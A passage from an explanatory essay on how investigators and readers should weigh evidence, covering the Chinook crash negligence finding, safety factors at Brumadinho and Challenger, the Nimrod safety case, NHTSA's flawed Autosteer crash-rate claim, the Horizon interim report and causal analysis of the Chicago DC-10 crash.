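4. They did neither.
5. Both were experienced and both were responsible for the aircraft's safety, so both were negligent.

The third step is sound. A helicopter flying by sight needed at least 1 kilometre of forward visibility at speeds under 140 knots, and 5.5 kilometres at higher speeds. A pilot who lost that visibility had to switch to instrument flying, which meant slowing down and climbing.

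According to the argument, the pilots were already negligent when they changed the waypoint, whatever happened afterwards. Wratten said he would have found gross negligence even if the helicopter had missed the hill, and the Ministry of Defence later argued that the pilots' earlier negligence would still have contributed to the crash even if there had been a technical failure in the last seconds. To defeat the argument, a critic therefore has to raise doubt about the situation at or before the waypoint change, because uncertainty about the end of the flight isn't enough.

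### The doubts on record

There were several such doubts. The first step of the argument depends on the helicopter working properly. A. N. Cable of the Air Accident Investigation Branch, the engineer who examined the wreckage, reported that he had found no sign of a malfunction that could have contributed to the accident, except possibly a radar altimeter fault, but that he could not positively verify that the helicopter had been working before the impact.

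Cable had in mind a failure of the bonded inserts that fixed components of the flight controls to pallets. An insert had already come loose on this helicopter after only a few hours' flying. Most of the inserts in the wreckage were detached, and he could not tell whether that had happened in the crash or before it. If a mounting came away in flight, the controls could jam or move without a command from the pilot. Such a fault could be temporary, so the pilots' final manoeuvre did not prove that they had been in control throughout.

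The evidence about the weather came from people who did not share the pilots' view. A yachtsman had seen the helicopter about two nautical miles from the lighthouse, flying level below the cloud. Pulford thought the cloud over the Mull was probably broken and that the crew had probably been in what pilots call a goldfish bowl, where they can see the water below but no horizon ahead. A crew can drift into cloud in those conditions without noticing. Day accepted that this was possible, but said the crew should in that case have acted at once. Wratten dismissed the idea that a false horizon had deceived them. Day and Wratten therefore reached the same verdict but disagreed about one of the facts it depended on.

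Group Captain Crawford, who commanded the helicopter's home base, held that Tapper had failed in his duty to keep the aircraft safe, but even he doubted the board's account of the crash. He wrote that the gentle climb was unrecognisable as a Chinook technique and went against the crew's instincts and training. He thought the crew had meant to follow the coast by sight and that something had distracted them.

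Neither pilot had a record of recklessness, and nobody could explain why they had flown as they did. Day called it "just incredible". But he and Wratten refused to consider the pilots' reasons because they thought this would be speculation. Their refusal helped their argument more than they acknowledged, because if careful pilots seldom behave this way, the behaviour is itself some evidence that the pilots faced a problem the investigators had not found.

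The argument's last step, from "the crew" to "both pilots", had even less evidence to support it. The helicopter had no voice recorder, so nobody knew whether one pilot had warned the other. The board had specifically declined to criticise Cook, who would have been fully occupied flying the helicopter and had little reason to doubt his captain.

In 1996, a Scottish sheriff heard 38 witnesses over 18 days at a public inquiry into the deaths. He applied the ordinary civil standard, the balance of probabilities, which requires a finding to be more likely true than not. Even by that standard, he could not find that the crew's choice of climb had caused the crash, and he described the board's conclusion as a speculative leap.

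### How Lord Philip's panel read "no doubt"

Parliamentary committees criticised the finding in 2000 and 2002, but the Ministry of Defence kept to it. The ministry said the rule required investigators to separate honest doubt from implausible conjecture, and that they could ignore a hypothesis with no evidence for it. In 2010 the Defence Secretary, Liam Fox, asked Lord Philip, a retired Scottish judge, and three senior politicians to review the evidence.

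Because the rule existed to offset an unfair procedure, Philip and colleagues read "absolutely" and "whatsoever" as covering doubts of any kind, including speculative ones. They also held that the test was objective, so how sure Day and Wratten felt had no bearing on whether there was any doubt. If a decision-maker's own certainty were enough, nobody could challenge his finding.

The board's members were competent officers, and they had doubts that were not irrational. On the panel's reading, this alone barred the reviewing officers from finding negligence. Cable's report independently led to the same result.

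The panel also objected to how Day had dealt with the alternatives. He had written that none of the factors suggested by the board and Crawford was likely to have prevented such an experienced crew from flying safely. Under a "no doubt" rule, an alternative explanation only has to be possible to count against a finding. Day's reasoning would justify preferring one explanation to another, but requiring the alternatives to be likely leaves the dead pilots to prove their innocence. Hine had warned against filling gaps in the evidence to support the most probable cause, and the panel concluded that the reviewing officers had done this.

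Day and Wratten had a serious answer to Cable's caveats. When the panel raised them, Day replied that Air Accident Investigation Branch reports always contain such caveats, because something is always missing from the wreckage. If they were enough, "no deceased aircrew could ever be found negligent". Cable said that in his experience it was never possible to prove that no malfunction had occurred before an impact, which partly supports Day.

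The panel left a small exception for doubts that no sensible decision-maker would entertain. Hine had also given examples of cases in which he thought the evidence would be overwhelming enough to find gross negligence. So investigators could meet the rule, though perhaps only when a recorder or a surviving witness had captured what the pilots did. Day's reply is a fair criticism of the rule, and the RAF could have asked for a lower standard. But a rule still binds investigators even if they can hardly ever satisfy it, and if they failed to satisfy this one, they could not state the conclusion.

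Day had also taken legal advice, apparently the first officer in his position to do so. The RAF lawyer who advised him first saw the board's report on the day he visited Day's headquarters, and could not find out where the rule came from. He reasoned that humans seldom achieve absolute certainty, that the standard must still be achievable, and that it could therefore be "whatever the RAF considers that it requires". His first two points are reasonable, but the third doesn't follow from them, since a standard can fall short of absolute certainty without being whatever the organisation wants. The panel found the advice inaccurate, and thought it had reassured the officers when it should have stressed the limits on their power.

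One part of the panel's reasoning is questionable. Philip and colleagues rejected the board's conclusion that the helicopter was in working order when it set out, because this was at best very likely and they required certainty. But the manual demanded certainty only for a finding of negligence, so the board could properly conclude, on a lower standard, that the helicopter had probably been in working order. It would be a mistake, though, to use that probable fact as a premise in an argument that needed certainty.

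On 13 July 2011, Fox told the House of Commons that the Defence Council had set the finding aside, and he apologised to the pilots' families. Hansard's *Mull of Kintyre Review* (2011) records that he defended Day and Wratten as men who had acted in good faith on legal advice, which an independent barrister had later endorsed but which had proved incorrect. But Jim Hood, an MP who had sat on the Defence Committee, said the air marshals had lacked the evidence for their decision and were "a serious part of the problem".

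The government withdrew the unsupported finding without replacing it, and the withdrawal was not a ruling that the pilots had flown carefully. According to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD publishes independent review of Chinook accident*, the cause is likely never to be known.

### One set of evidence under several standards

The calculation below uses invented percentages to show how the board, the sheriff and the reviewing officers could look at the same evidence and disagree. The first three rows are the board's scenarios, and the fourth represents Cable's concern.

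| What happened | Chance that it happened | Chance that the pilots were negligent, if it did | First chance × second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilots chose too gentle a climb. | 45% | 90% | 40.5% |
| They had not decided what to do until the last seconds. | 25% | 80% | 20% |
| They chose a suitable climb but did not achieve it. | 15% | 40% | 6% |
| A malfunction that left no trace took away their control. | 15% | 10% | 1.5% |
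| **Total** | **100%** | | **68%** |

At 45%, the gentle climb is the most probable explanation, so the board could name it as such. But it is still less likely than not, so the sheriff was right to say he could not establish it on the balance of probabilities. A reader should check whether the evidence shows only that an explanation is the most probable one, or also that it is more likely than not.

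Negligence is more likely than any single scenario because the pilots might have been negligent in several of them. At 68%, it would meet the civil standard even though the cause of the crash does not. This is the best argument for the reviewing officers' approach of judging the pilots without settling exactly what happened. But a 32% chance that the pilots were not negligent is far too high for a criminal conviction, let alone for the "no doubt" standard. The 68% figure also doesn't distinguish between the two pilots. The chance that both were negligent can't be higher than 68%, and would be lower if one of them might have been blameless.

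If investigators then found new evidence that was 50 times more probable if the pilots were negligent than if they weren't, the odds of negligence would rise, by Bayes' rule, from 68:32 to about 106:1, a probability of 99%. Many juries would convict on that, but there would still be about a 1% chance that the pilots weren't negligent. More evidence of this kind would reduce that chance but never to zero, because multiplying the odds by a finite number never makes them infinite.

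"No doubt whatsoever" therefore can't work as a very high probability threshold. It makes better sense as a requirement to rule out every explanation that an informed person has seriously raised. Lord Philip's panel applied it in close to this way, and investigators can check whether they have met it.

The same arithmetic explains why anyone would want so severe a rule. Let *B* be the good done by a correct finding of negligence, *C* the harm done by a wrong one, and *p* the probability that the pilots were negligent. Making the finding does more good than harm on average only if

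*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means *p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

The threshold is 50% if a wrong finding does as much harm as a correct one does good, and 90% if it does nine times as much harm. Nobody can discipline a dead pilot, and W. H. Tench, a former head of the Air Accident Investigation Branch, had advised the government in 1986 that assessing negligence did nothing to establish causes or prevent accidents. Day and Wratten themselves agreed that there was little point in such findings. If *B*, the good a correct finding does, is close to zero, the threshold is close to 100%.

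In 1997, partly because of this case, the UK stopped letting boards of inquiry attribute blame or negligence in cases of unnatural death or serious injury.

### Margins of safety

Engineers often express an acceptance criterion as a factor of safety, which is the strength of a structure divided by the load on it. At a factor of 1, the structure is about to fail. Engineers ask for more than 1 because the strength and the load are both estimates.

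A dam holding mining waste at Brumadinho, Brazil, collapsed on 25 January 2019 and killed 270 people. Engineers from the German inspection company TÜV SÜD had declared it stable in 2018. Waterlogged waste can lose much of its strength when loaded faster than the water can drain out. The calculated factor of safety for that condition was about 1.09, while engineers commonly expect at least 1.3.

A factor of 1.09 means the dam is calculated to be 9% stronger than it needs to be, but that calculation is uncertain. Suppose, for illustration, that the estimate of the strength has a standard error of 10% and that errors follow a normal distribution. A calculated factor of 1.09 then leaves about a one in five chance that the true factor is below 1, compared with about one in a hundred for a calculated factor of 1.3. The extra margin allows for this uncertainty, so an engineer who accepts a smaller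 one needs a reason to believe that her estimate is unusually precise.

An engineer could be certain that she had correctly calculated a dam's factor of safety as 1.09 and still have no grounds for calling the dam stable, if the criterion was 1.3. A reader should look for the criterion in a document written before the calculation. If it first appears afterwards, the engineer may have chosen it to fit the result.

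A factor of safety can also be meaningless, as the physicist Richard Feynman argued after the space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal these joints. Gas had partly eroded some of the O-rings on earlier flights, and NASA had kept flying the shuttle.

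Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, examined NASA's reasoning in an appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986). On one flight, erosion had reached a third of an O-ring's radius. In a separate experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one radius. NASA officials divided the second figure by the first and said that there was "a safety factor of three".

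Feynman replied by comparing the O-rings to a bridge. Engineers may design a bridge to carry three times its expected load without damage, which allows for heavier traffic or weaker steel than they planned for. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge does not have a safety factor of three, and its design has failed even though it is still standing. The O-rings were not designed to erode, so the acceptance criterion was zero erosion, which the rings had already failed to meet.

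NASA's figure was also valid only if the next flight would not erode a ring much more deeply than the last, which nobody had established. The erosion varied from flight to flight for reasons the engineers did not understand. They had a mathematical model of it, but Feynman noted that some of the measurements used to build the model were twice as high as its curve. An error that large would use up most of a margin of three, even before allowing for conditions outside the data, such as an unusually cold morning.

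### Safety work accepted before it was finished

Many acceptance criteria are conditions rather than numbers. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its authors must normally list every serious hazard and show that each is under control, so the conclusion that the whole system is safe depends on every entry in the list.

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the company had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified". The Ministry of Defence's project team still accepted the safety case.

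An open hazard is one that nobody has yet shown to be under control. An unclassified hazard weakens the argument more, because nobody has rated its risk and it can't be compared with the criterion. With that many entries unfinished, the safety case could not support the conclusion that the aircraft was acceptably safe. A reader could have found this by counting entries, without knowing anything about fuel pipes.

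Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had been flying for about 30 years. A long record is evidence of safety, but weak evidence about rare disasters, and the ministry had commissioned a safety case to look for hazards that had not yet caused one. If the people writing the safety case start by assuming the aircraft is safe, an unfinished entry looks like incomplete paperwork rather than a possible hazard.

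The Chinook that crashed on the Mull of Kintyre was an HC-2. In 1993 the military test centre at Boscombe Down could not support that version's release into service, partly because the testers could not verify the software that controlled the engines. According to Philip and colleagues, the testers called the risk "unquantifiable" and recommended extra checks before flight and a weight limit of 18 tonnes. The official responsible approved the HC-2 that November with those restrictions.

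Restrictions are a legitimate way to meet a criterion if they address the hazard. The weight limit partly did this by keeping the helicopter light enough to land on one engine if the other failed, so an engine failure would be less dangerous however often it happened. It did not address the risk that both engines would malfunction or that a false warning would distract a pilot.

In 2000, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found the ministry's assurances about the software unconvincing. The ministry set out its reasons for releasing the helicopter with limits, and added that the manufacturer had delivered it on time and below budget, and that it performed better than the RAF had asked for. Delivery time, cost and performance are separate acceptance criteria, and don't show whether the software was safe.

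### The families' campaign since 2011

The release of the HC-2 is now the main subject of dispute. In 2011 Fox told Parliament that anyone alleging a cover-up of the helicopter's technical faults would find no support in Lord Philip's report. West Coast Today's *Former Defence Secretary* reports that by June 2026 he had changed his mind and asked the Prime Minister for a fresh review, because newer evidence suggested that the ministry had given the panel incorrect information about whether the helicopter was airworthy.

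The relatives had meanwhile gone to court over the government's refusal to order a new inquiry. The High Court refused them permission for a judicial review. The hearing was listed for 14 July 2026 (Butcher, 2026, *Chinook Justice Campaign -v- Secretary of State for Defence*). According to West Coast Today's *Chinook families vow to fight on*, the judge held that they had applied too late and did not rule on their evidence. Their solicitor said they would go to the European Court of Human Rights. Two members of Lord Philip's panel, Baroness Liddell and Lord Bruce, have backed calls for a further investigation.

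West Coast Today's *‘Meet us and listen’* later reported that the ministry had recalled about 280 files from its archive and was due to give Parliament answers to 20 of the campaign's questions. It also reported that, according to a High Court judgment, Boscombe Down sent a message on the day of the crash stating in strong terms that the HC-2 should not be flown. Lord Philip's panel knew that the testers there had suspended their own flights around that time, but wrote that such a suspension did not cancel RAF squadrons' clearance to fly. The message may show that the testers' concern extended beyond trial flights.

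In the Chinook Justice Campaign's *Andy Burnham supported us before becoming PM* (26 October 2026), the families were still asking for an independent review. They wrote that the ministry's own memos show the helicopter was not airworthy. If they are right, the RAF should not have been carrying passengers in it, whatever caused the crash. To conclude that a fault brought the helicopter down, they would also need evidence about its last seconds, but most of that evidence burned or was never recorded.

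## Missing data and the claim that no problem was found

The Chinook investigators knew how much of their evidence had burned, but gaps are harder to notice in a table of figures, because a total looks complete even when some of the entries behind it are blank. An investigator can then calculate a precise rate from records too incomplete to support one. It is a similar mistake to conclude that no problem exists because a search didn't find one.

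### NHTSA's claim about Autosteer

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S hit a lorry that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the car's driver died. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, which controls the car's speed and uses a component called Autosteer to keep it in its lane. Drivers using it are supposed to keep watching the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, investigated Autopilot and closed the case on 19 January 2017 without identifying a defect.

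The closing report, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), includes one paragraph on crash rates. The investigators used mileage and airbag records that Tesla had supplied for 43,781 cars. They divided the number of crashes in which an airbag deployed by the miles driven, both before and after Tesla installed Autosteer. They wrote that the crash rate "dropped by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation". Autocar's *Tesla Autosteer ability to reduce accidents challenged by report* gives the rates as 1.3 deployments per million miles before and 0.8 after.

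The paragraph gave no counts of crashes or miles, so readers could not tell how much of the drop might be chance. According to a footnote, the rates covered all driving, whether or not the driver was using Autopilot. Even a flawless calculation would therefore have compared cars with and without Autosteer installed, rather than driving with Autosteer on and off. Fortune (2017) nevertheless reported that the data supported Elon Musk's claims that Autopilot was preventing accidents and even saving lives.

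Quality Control Systems, a data analysis company in Maryland, asked NHTSA for the underlying data in February 2017 and sued for it in June. NHTSA refused the request, saying that disclosure would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". NHTSA released the data in November 2018, after a court opinion went against it. The company published its replication, *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System*, in February 2019.

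### How missing miles inflate a crash rate

If an investigator counts every crash but is missing some of the miles, the crash rate comes out too high. A comparison between two periods can still be accurate if the same share of miles is missing from each. In NHTSA's calculation, a far larger share was probably missing from the period before Autosteer.

NHTSA had asked Tesla for each car's mileage when Tesla installed Autosteer. Tesla instead supplied the last reading before the installation and the next reading after it, which were often far apart. Suppose a car's last reading without Autosteer was 3,000 miles, its next reading with it was 13,000, and its final reading was 25,000. NHTSA counted 3,000 miles before and 12,000 after, and ignored the 10,000 in between, but still counted any crash during those miles. If Tesla had installed Autosteer at 12,000 miles, the true "before" mileage was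 four times what NHTSA counted, while the true "after" mileage was only 8% higher.

The table below uses Quality Control Systems' figures. Each cell gives airbag deployments, the miles NHTSA counted, and the resulting rate per million miles. The totals include another 135 cars with unusual gaps in their records.

| What Tesla's records contain | Cars | Before Autosteer | After Autosteer |
|---|---|---|---|
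| Matching readings, so the mileage at installation is known | 5,714 | 32 in 42.0m (0.76) | 64 in 52.8m (1.21) |
| Two readings with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 in 22.7m (1.59) | 45 in 63.2m (0.71) |
| Only a reading from some time after installation | 14,260 | 15 in 0 miles | 46 in 78.4m (0.59) |
| Neither reading | 14,791 | 3 in 0 miles | 32 in 41.5m (0.77) |
| **All cars** | **43,781** | **86 in 64.8m (1.33)** | **192 in 235.9m (0.81)** |

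In two of the groups, NHTSA counted 18 crashes but no miles before Autosteer. It apparently assumed that the cars with neither reading left the factory with Autosteer, although three of them had crashed without it. Removing only those 18 crashes lowers the overall "before" rate from 1.33 to 1.05 and shrinks the drop from 39% to 22%.

The 8,881 cars with a gap between readings are a bigger problem. They drove about 59 million uncounted miles, 2.6 times the "before" mileage that NHTSA counted for them. Nobody outside Tesla knows how many of those miles came before installation and how many came after. If they all came after, the overall crash rate fell by 51%, but if they all came before, it rose by 17%. The unknown miles of the 14,260 cars with only a later reading would widen this range.

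So the data could not establish whether the crash rate had gone down or up. Quality Control Systems found that the gaps were concentrated among cars with very few counted miles before Autosteer, which makes a rise more plausible than the range alone suggests. Quality Control Systems also pointed out that NHTSA would have reported an even larger drop if more of the installation readings had been missing.

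The same check works on any report with missing data. The reader asks what the missing values would have to be to reverse the conclusion, and then whether those values are plausible.

### The cars with complete records

The two readings matched for 5,714 cars, so Quality Control Systems could calculate both rates without guessing. The rate rose from 0.76 to 1.21 deployments per million miles, an increase of 59%.

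That increase could be chance, because it is based on only 96 crashes. If Autosteer made no difference, the crashes should divide in proportion to the miles. About 44.3% of the miles came before installation, so we would expect 42.5 crashes before and 53.5 after, but there were 32 and 64. The standard deviation of the "before" count is √(96 × 0.443 × 0.557), or about 4.9, so the observed count is 2.2 standard deviations below the expected one. If Autosteer had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 4% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 4% to 143%.

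Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, though not an extremely unlikely one, and the true increase could be very small. Quality Control Systems' own test, a logistic regression that also accounted for mileage, gave a stronger result, with the odds of an airbag deployment 2.4 times higher when Autosteer was installed. But the same regression implied that driving further made a crash less likely. The company admitted this might mean that even these records were not accurate enough. It also offered a less troubling explanation, that a car covers fewer miles while it is being repaired after a crash.

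Tesla replied that the analysis had "dismissed the data from all but 5714 vehicles", and that these cars' mileage was only about 0.5% of the total for all Teslas by 2019. The comparison with total mileage is irrelevant, since later driving can't fill gaps in records from 2016. The complaint about discarded cars is stronger, but most of them lacked the readings that NHTSA's own calculation needed, and NHTSA was wrong to use them anyway.

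Tesla could have made a stronger objection from the same table. After installation, the 5,714 cars had 1.21 crashes per million miles, while all the other cars in the data had about 0.70. A difference that large would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. Both groups had Autosteer by then, so something else was different about the 5,714, and it might also explain why their crash rate rose.

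A former government statistician writing in Hackaday was suspicious for a similar reason. Cars that came with Autosteer from the factory had almost the same crash rate as the 5,714 cars had before they received it. He suggested that early adopters might have driven less cautiously or tested the new feature recklessly, or that the first versions of the software had bugs.

The comparison also has a survivorship problem. It excludes cars written off before Tesla installed Autosteer but can include cars written off afterwards, so some of the worst crashes are missing from the "before" count only. Quality Control Systems recognised the problem and remarked that 83 of the 86 cars that crashed before Autosteer were still on the road after it was installed. A comparison with Teslas of the same age that never had Autopilot would have been better, but NHTSA had not asked for data on those cars.

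Some biases would instead make Autosteer look safer. According to The Drive's *NHTSA's Flawed Autopilot Safety Study Unmasked*, NHTSA did not seem to have controlled for automatic emergency braking and collision warnings. Tesla had enabled both before Autosteer, so some of the pre-Autosteer miles were driven without them, which would make the later miles look safer whatever Autosteer did. The data from the 5,714 cars are good evidence against NHTSA's claim of a 40% drop, but poor evidence that Autosteer caused crashes. Claims Journal noted that Quality Control Systems drew no conclusion about how safe Autopilot was.

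NHTSA told reporters in 2019 that it was reviewing the replication "with interest". The year before, after Tesla cited the agency's figure following another death, NHTSA had called its calculation a "cursory comparison" that "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology", according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2018). The agency said it had only wanted to know whether cars with Autosteer had a higher crash rate, which could have meant that it needed to investigate further.

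Checking whether crashes have increased is a reasonable purpose for a rough calculation, but the missing miles made this one less suited to it. Leaving out earlier miles overstates the earlier crash rate, which can hide an increase. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, was more forgiving and told Claims Journal that an overworked agency had done a "back of the envelope calculation" that probably took on more significance than anyone intended.

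Crash records can be missing as well as mileage records, and missing crashes make the crash rate too low. In a letter to NHTSA that Senator Markey's office (2026) published in June, two US senators objected that Tesla's current safety statistics rely on data that cars transmit automatically. A severe crash can destroy the transmitting equipment. The senators also complained that NHTSA still doesn't require manufacturers to report how far their vehicles have driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports it collects.

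### No evidence of a problem and evidence of no problem

NHTSA's investigators were more careful about defects than about crash rates. They had identified no defects, but added that closing the case "does not constitute a finding by NHTSA that no safety-related defect exists". Nearly seven years later, Tesla recalled every model with any version of Autopilot. It had concluded that the system's controls might be insufficient in certain circumstances, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

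How much we learn from a fruitless search depends on how likely it was to find the problem if there was one. Suppose a surveyor thinks there is a 50% chance that a house has dry rot. She will find any rot nine times out of ten if she lifts the floorboards, but only one time in ten if she just walks through the rooms. If she finds none, she can truthfully report "no evidence of dry rot" after either search, but by Bayes' rule the chance that the house has it falls to 9% after the thorough search and only to 47% after the walk. A reader who sees "no evidence of" in a report should therefore look for a description of the search.

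When a search consists of repeated trials, there is a simple way to calculate how much a clean result shows. Let *p* be the probability that any one trial fails. If the trials are independent, the probability that *n* of them all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that a clean result leaves reasonably open is, by convention, the one at which such a result would happen only 5% of the time:

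(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

By the rule of three, the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n* when there are no failures in *n* trials.

After 30 clean trials, the bound is 3/30, or 10% (the exact figure is 9.5%). After 3,000, it is 0.1%. Suppose a device is acceptable only if it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. A device that fails at exactly that rate would pass 30 trials in a row 97% of the time, so a buyer learns almost nothing from 30 clean trials about whether the device is acceptable. It would pass 3,000 in a row only 5% of the time.

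The bound depends on three assumptions. The trials have to be independent, so testing one device 3,000 times is not the same as testing 3,000 devices. They also have to resemble real use, and the testers have to notice every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*, because failures are then twice as common as the records show. The same assumptions matter when AI developers report that their tests found no dangerous capability.

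### Second Sight's report on Horizon

The UK Post Office uses a computer system called Horizon to record transactions in its branches. Sub-postmasters, who run many of these branches under contract, could have to cover any shortfall in their accounts, and the Post Office prosecuted some of them. Many said the system was at fault. In 2012, after discussions with the MP James Arbuthnot and the campaign group Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance, the Post Office appointed the forensic accountants Second Sight to investigate.

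Second Sight published its *Interim Report into alleged problems with the Horizon system* on 8 July 2013. Its first preliminary conclusion was that the investigators had "so far found no evidence of system wide (systemic) problems" in Horizon's software. The next was that two defects in the software had affected 76 branches.

The Post Office had told Second Sight about both defects. One produced discrepancies at 62 branches, which the Post Office said it had resolved without loss to any sub-postmaster. The other affected 14 branches in 2011, but nobody at the Post Office knew until it recurred a year later and a sub-postmaster reported an unexplained shortfall. The Post Office investigated in 2012 but could not find the cause. Fujitsu, the company that monitored and corrected the software, found it early in 2013. By then, the Post Office appeared to have asked branches to make good incorrect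 amounts after the first occurrence.

The two conclusions are compatible if "systemic" means "affecting the whole network", as the words "system wide" suggest. The 76 branches were about 0.6% of more than 11,800. But a sub-postmaster accused of losing money needs to know whether a defect could have caused the shortfall in one branch, and a defect doesn't have to be widespread to do that. Second Sight was investigating only 47 cases, fewer than the number of branches the known defects had affected, so it made sense to look for rare defects that could explain them.

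Second Sight's search was also too incomplete for the absence of other reported defects to mean much. Second Sight had drafted 29 "Spot Reviews", each examining one issue from a sub-postmaster's case, and the interim report covered four of them. Some of the Post Office's replies described its standard procedures and controls instead of showing what had happened. In several cases, the Post Office had kept little or no documentation after seven years, and the same retention policy applied to Horizon's data.

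Even if the four reviews had been a random sample of all the issues, and had shown conclusively that the software was not to blame in any of them, software defects could still have caused half of the sub-postmasters' complaints. The approximation 3/*n* fails for a sample this small, but the exact equation gives an upper bound of 53%. The system's good record on ordinary transactions would not rule this out either. Horizon processed over six million transactions a day, so a fault in one in a million would have occurred about six times a day.

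Second Sight itself drew a doubtful inference from how few new cases it received. The Post Office had told all its branches about the investigation, and this produced only 14 more cases. Second Sight thought this suggested that the vast majority of sub-postmasters were "at least reasonably happy" with Horizon. They may have been, but sub-postmasters who blamed their own arithmetic for a shortfall, or who feared the Post Office's attention, would also have stayed silent.

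Elsewhere, the investigators recognised how hard it is to prove a negative. The Post Office could not easily show that nobody had got around its controls. Second Sight remarked that sub-postmasters had been in the same position, since they could not prove that a shortfall was *not* the result of their own mistakes or crimes. If neither side can prove its negative, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof, and under their contracts the sub-postmasters carried almost all of the commercial risk.

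Post Office managers saw the value of the sentence about systemic problems before the report came out. Baker's email *Second Sight Interim Report* (2013), sent to the chief executive, Paula Vennells, and her colleagues, introduced the sentence with "First, the good news". Baker quoted it in full, including "so far", and mentioned that Second Sight had accepted most of the Post Office's suggested changes.

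The Post Office (2013) stated publicly that the report "confirms that no system wide problems have been found". It left out "so far", and the word "confirms" made an unfinished search sound complete. In the same statement, Vennells went further, saying the review made it clear that both Horizon and its supporting processes "function effectively across our network". The statement did not mention the 76 branches.

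Her claim about the computer system had some support. Second Sight had written that Horizon appeared to work "almost all of the time" and ran smoothly for most users, though it added in the same sentence that some combinations of events could trigger problems. Her claim about supporting processes contradicted the report, which concluded that the Post Office failed to identify the root causes of problems and that its responses could appear unhelpful. Second Sight also described how hard it was for sub-postmasters to dispute a correction to their accounts.

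In December 2019, the High Court held that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts on numerous occasions.

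## Whether the stated cause is the right one

A shortfall in a sub-postmaster's accounts could come from a software defect, a theft or a miscounted till. An investigator who blames the defect is claiming both that the accounts would have balanced without it and that the evidence fits a defect better than it fits theft or miscounting. She can establish one of these claims in her report and only assume the other.

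### The counterfactual test

In the counterfactual test, an investigator asks whether the outcome would still have happened without the supposed cause. The accident analyst Peter Ladkin (2012), in *Root Cause Analysis*, traces the test to the philosopher David Lewis, who took it from David Hume. The investigator imagines a world as similar as possible to the real one, but without the supposed cause. If the outcome does not happen in that world, the supposed cause was a necessary causal factor.

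Many things that nobody would call the cause pass the counterfactual test. In an example of Ladkin's, a cyclist sees smoke near his house, rides off in a hurry without watching for nails, and gets a puncture. Ladkin uses the story to criticise an engineering standard that defines a cause as whatever "leads to" a failure. But the smoke also passes the counterfactual test, since without it the cyclist would not have ridden over the nails. An investigator who calls one factor *the* cause needs a further reason for choosing it, such as that someone could have prevented it.

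The test can also miss real causes. If two leaks each supply enough fuel for a fire, removing either one leaves the fire burning, so the test rules out both. An investigator who suspects this has to remove the two leaks together.

### Why-Because Analysis

Ladkin and his colleague Karsten Loer built Why-Because Analysis around the counterfactual test. In outline, the analyst works like this:

1. Choose the event to explain, collect the facts that seem relevant, and decide how far back to go.
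2. Pick out the facts that seem to have caused the event directly, and check each with the counterfactual test. Draw an arrow from each cause to the event.
3. Do the same for each of those causes, and continue backwards.
4. Check that the causes listed for each event are jointly sufficient to explain it.
5. Add whatever is missing, and label it as an assumption if there is no evidence for it.

The fourth step uses what Ladkin calls the Causal Completeness Test. The analyst asks whether all the listed causes could have been present without the event happening. If so, the list is incomplete.

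In *Formalism Helps in Describing Accidents*, Ladkin and Loer describe an aircraft that stalls (its wings lose lift) and hits the ground. If it stalls at 100 feet, the stall seems enough to explain the crash. At 6,000 feet a pilot would normally have room to recover, so the analyst has to add that the pilot did not recover in time. Ladkin and Loer would add this even at 100 feet, because writing it down might prompt someone to study how to recover from a stall that low.

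Ladkin reports that a beginner can produce a passable first analysis in under two hours, but that beginners find it hard to extract the right facts from a narrative. The method can show that the collected facts leave something unexplained, but it can't reveal a fact that nobody has collected.

### The missing link in the Chicago DC-10 report

On 25 May 1979, American Airlines flight 191 was taking off from Chicago O'Hare when its left engine tore away, along with the pylon that held it and about three feet of the wing's front edge. The DC-10 climbed to about 325 feet, rolled to the left and crashed, killing all 271 people on board and two on the ground.

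The official probable cause appears in the NTSB's *American Airlines, Inc., DC-10, N110AA*. Improper maintenance had damaged the pylon, and losing the engine made the left wing's outboard slats retract. Slats are panels on the front edge of a wing that let it fly slowly without stalling. The accident also disabled the stall warning and the system that tells pilots when the slats on the two wings don't match. Ladkin and Loer set out the statement as a chain:

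maintenance damage → engine separates → slats retract and both warnings fail → left wing stalls → aircraft rolls → crash

Ladkin and Loer questioned the link just before the stall. A warning system only informs the pilots and has no effect on the airflow over a wing, so it is unclear why the failed warnings are in the causal chain. The retracted slats don't fully explain the stall either. In the body of the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1979), Ladkin and Loer found simulator tests showing that pilots could still control the aircraft as long as it flew faster than the left wing's new stalling speed of 159 knots.

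The investigators also explained in the body of the report why the crew flew more slowly than that. The pilots could not see the wing from the cockpit and had no warning about the slats, so they followed the airline's procedure for an ordinary engine failure. This required slowing towards a set climbing speed, which was 6 knots below the speed at which the damaged wing stalled. The roll began at 159 knots. The pilots probably did not recognise the roll as a stall, because they knew their prescribed speed was normally well above stalling speed.

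So the chain also needs to include the pilots flying too slowly for the damaged wing, after the failures and before the stall. Including this explains how the failed warnings contributed, because working ones would probably have led the crew to speed up.

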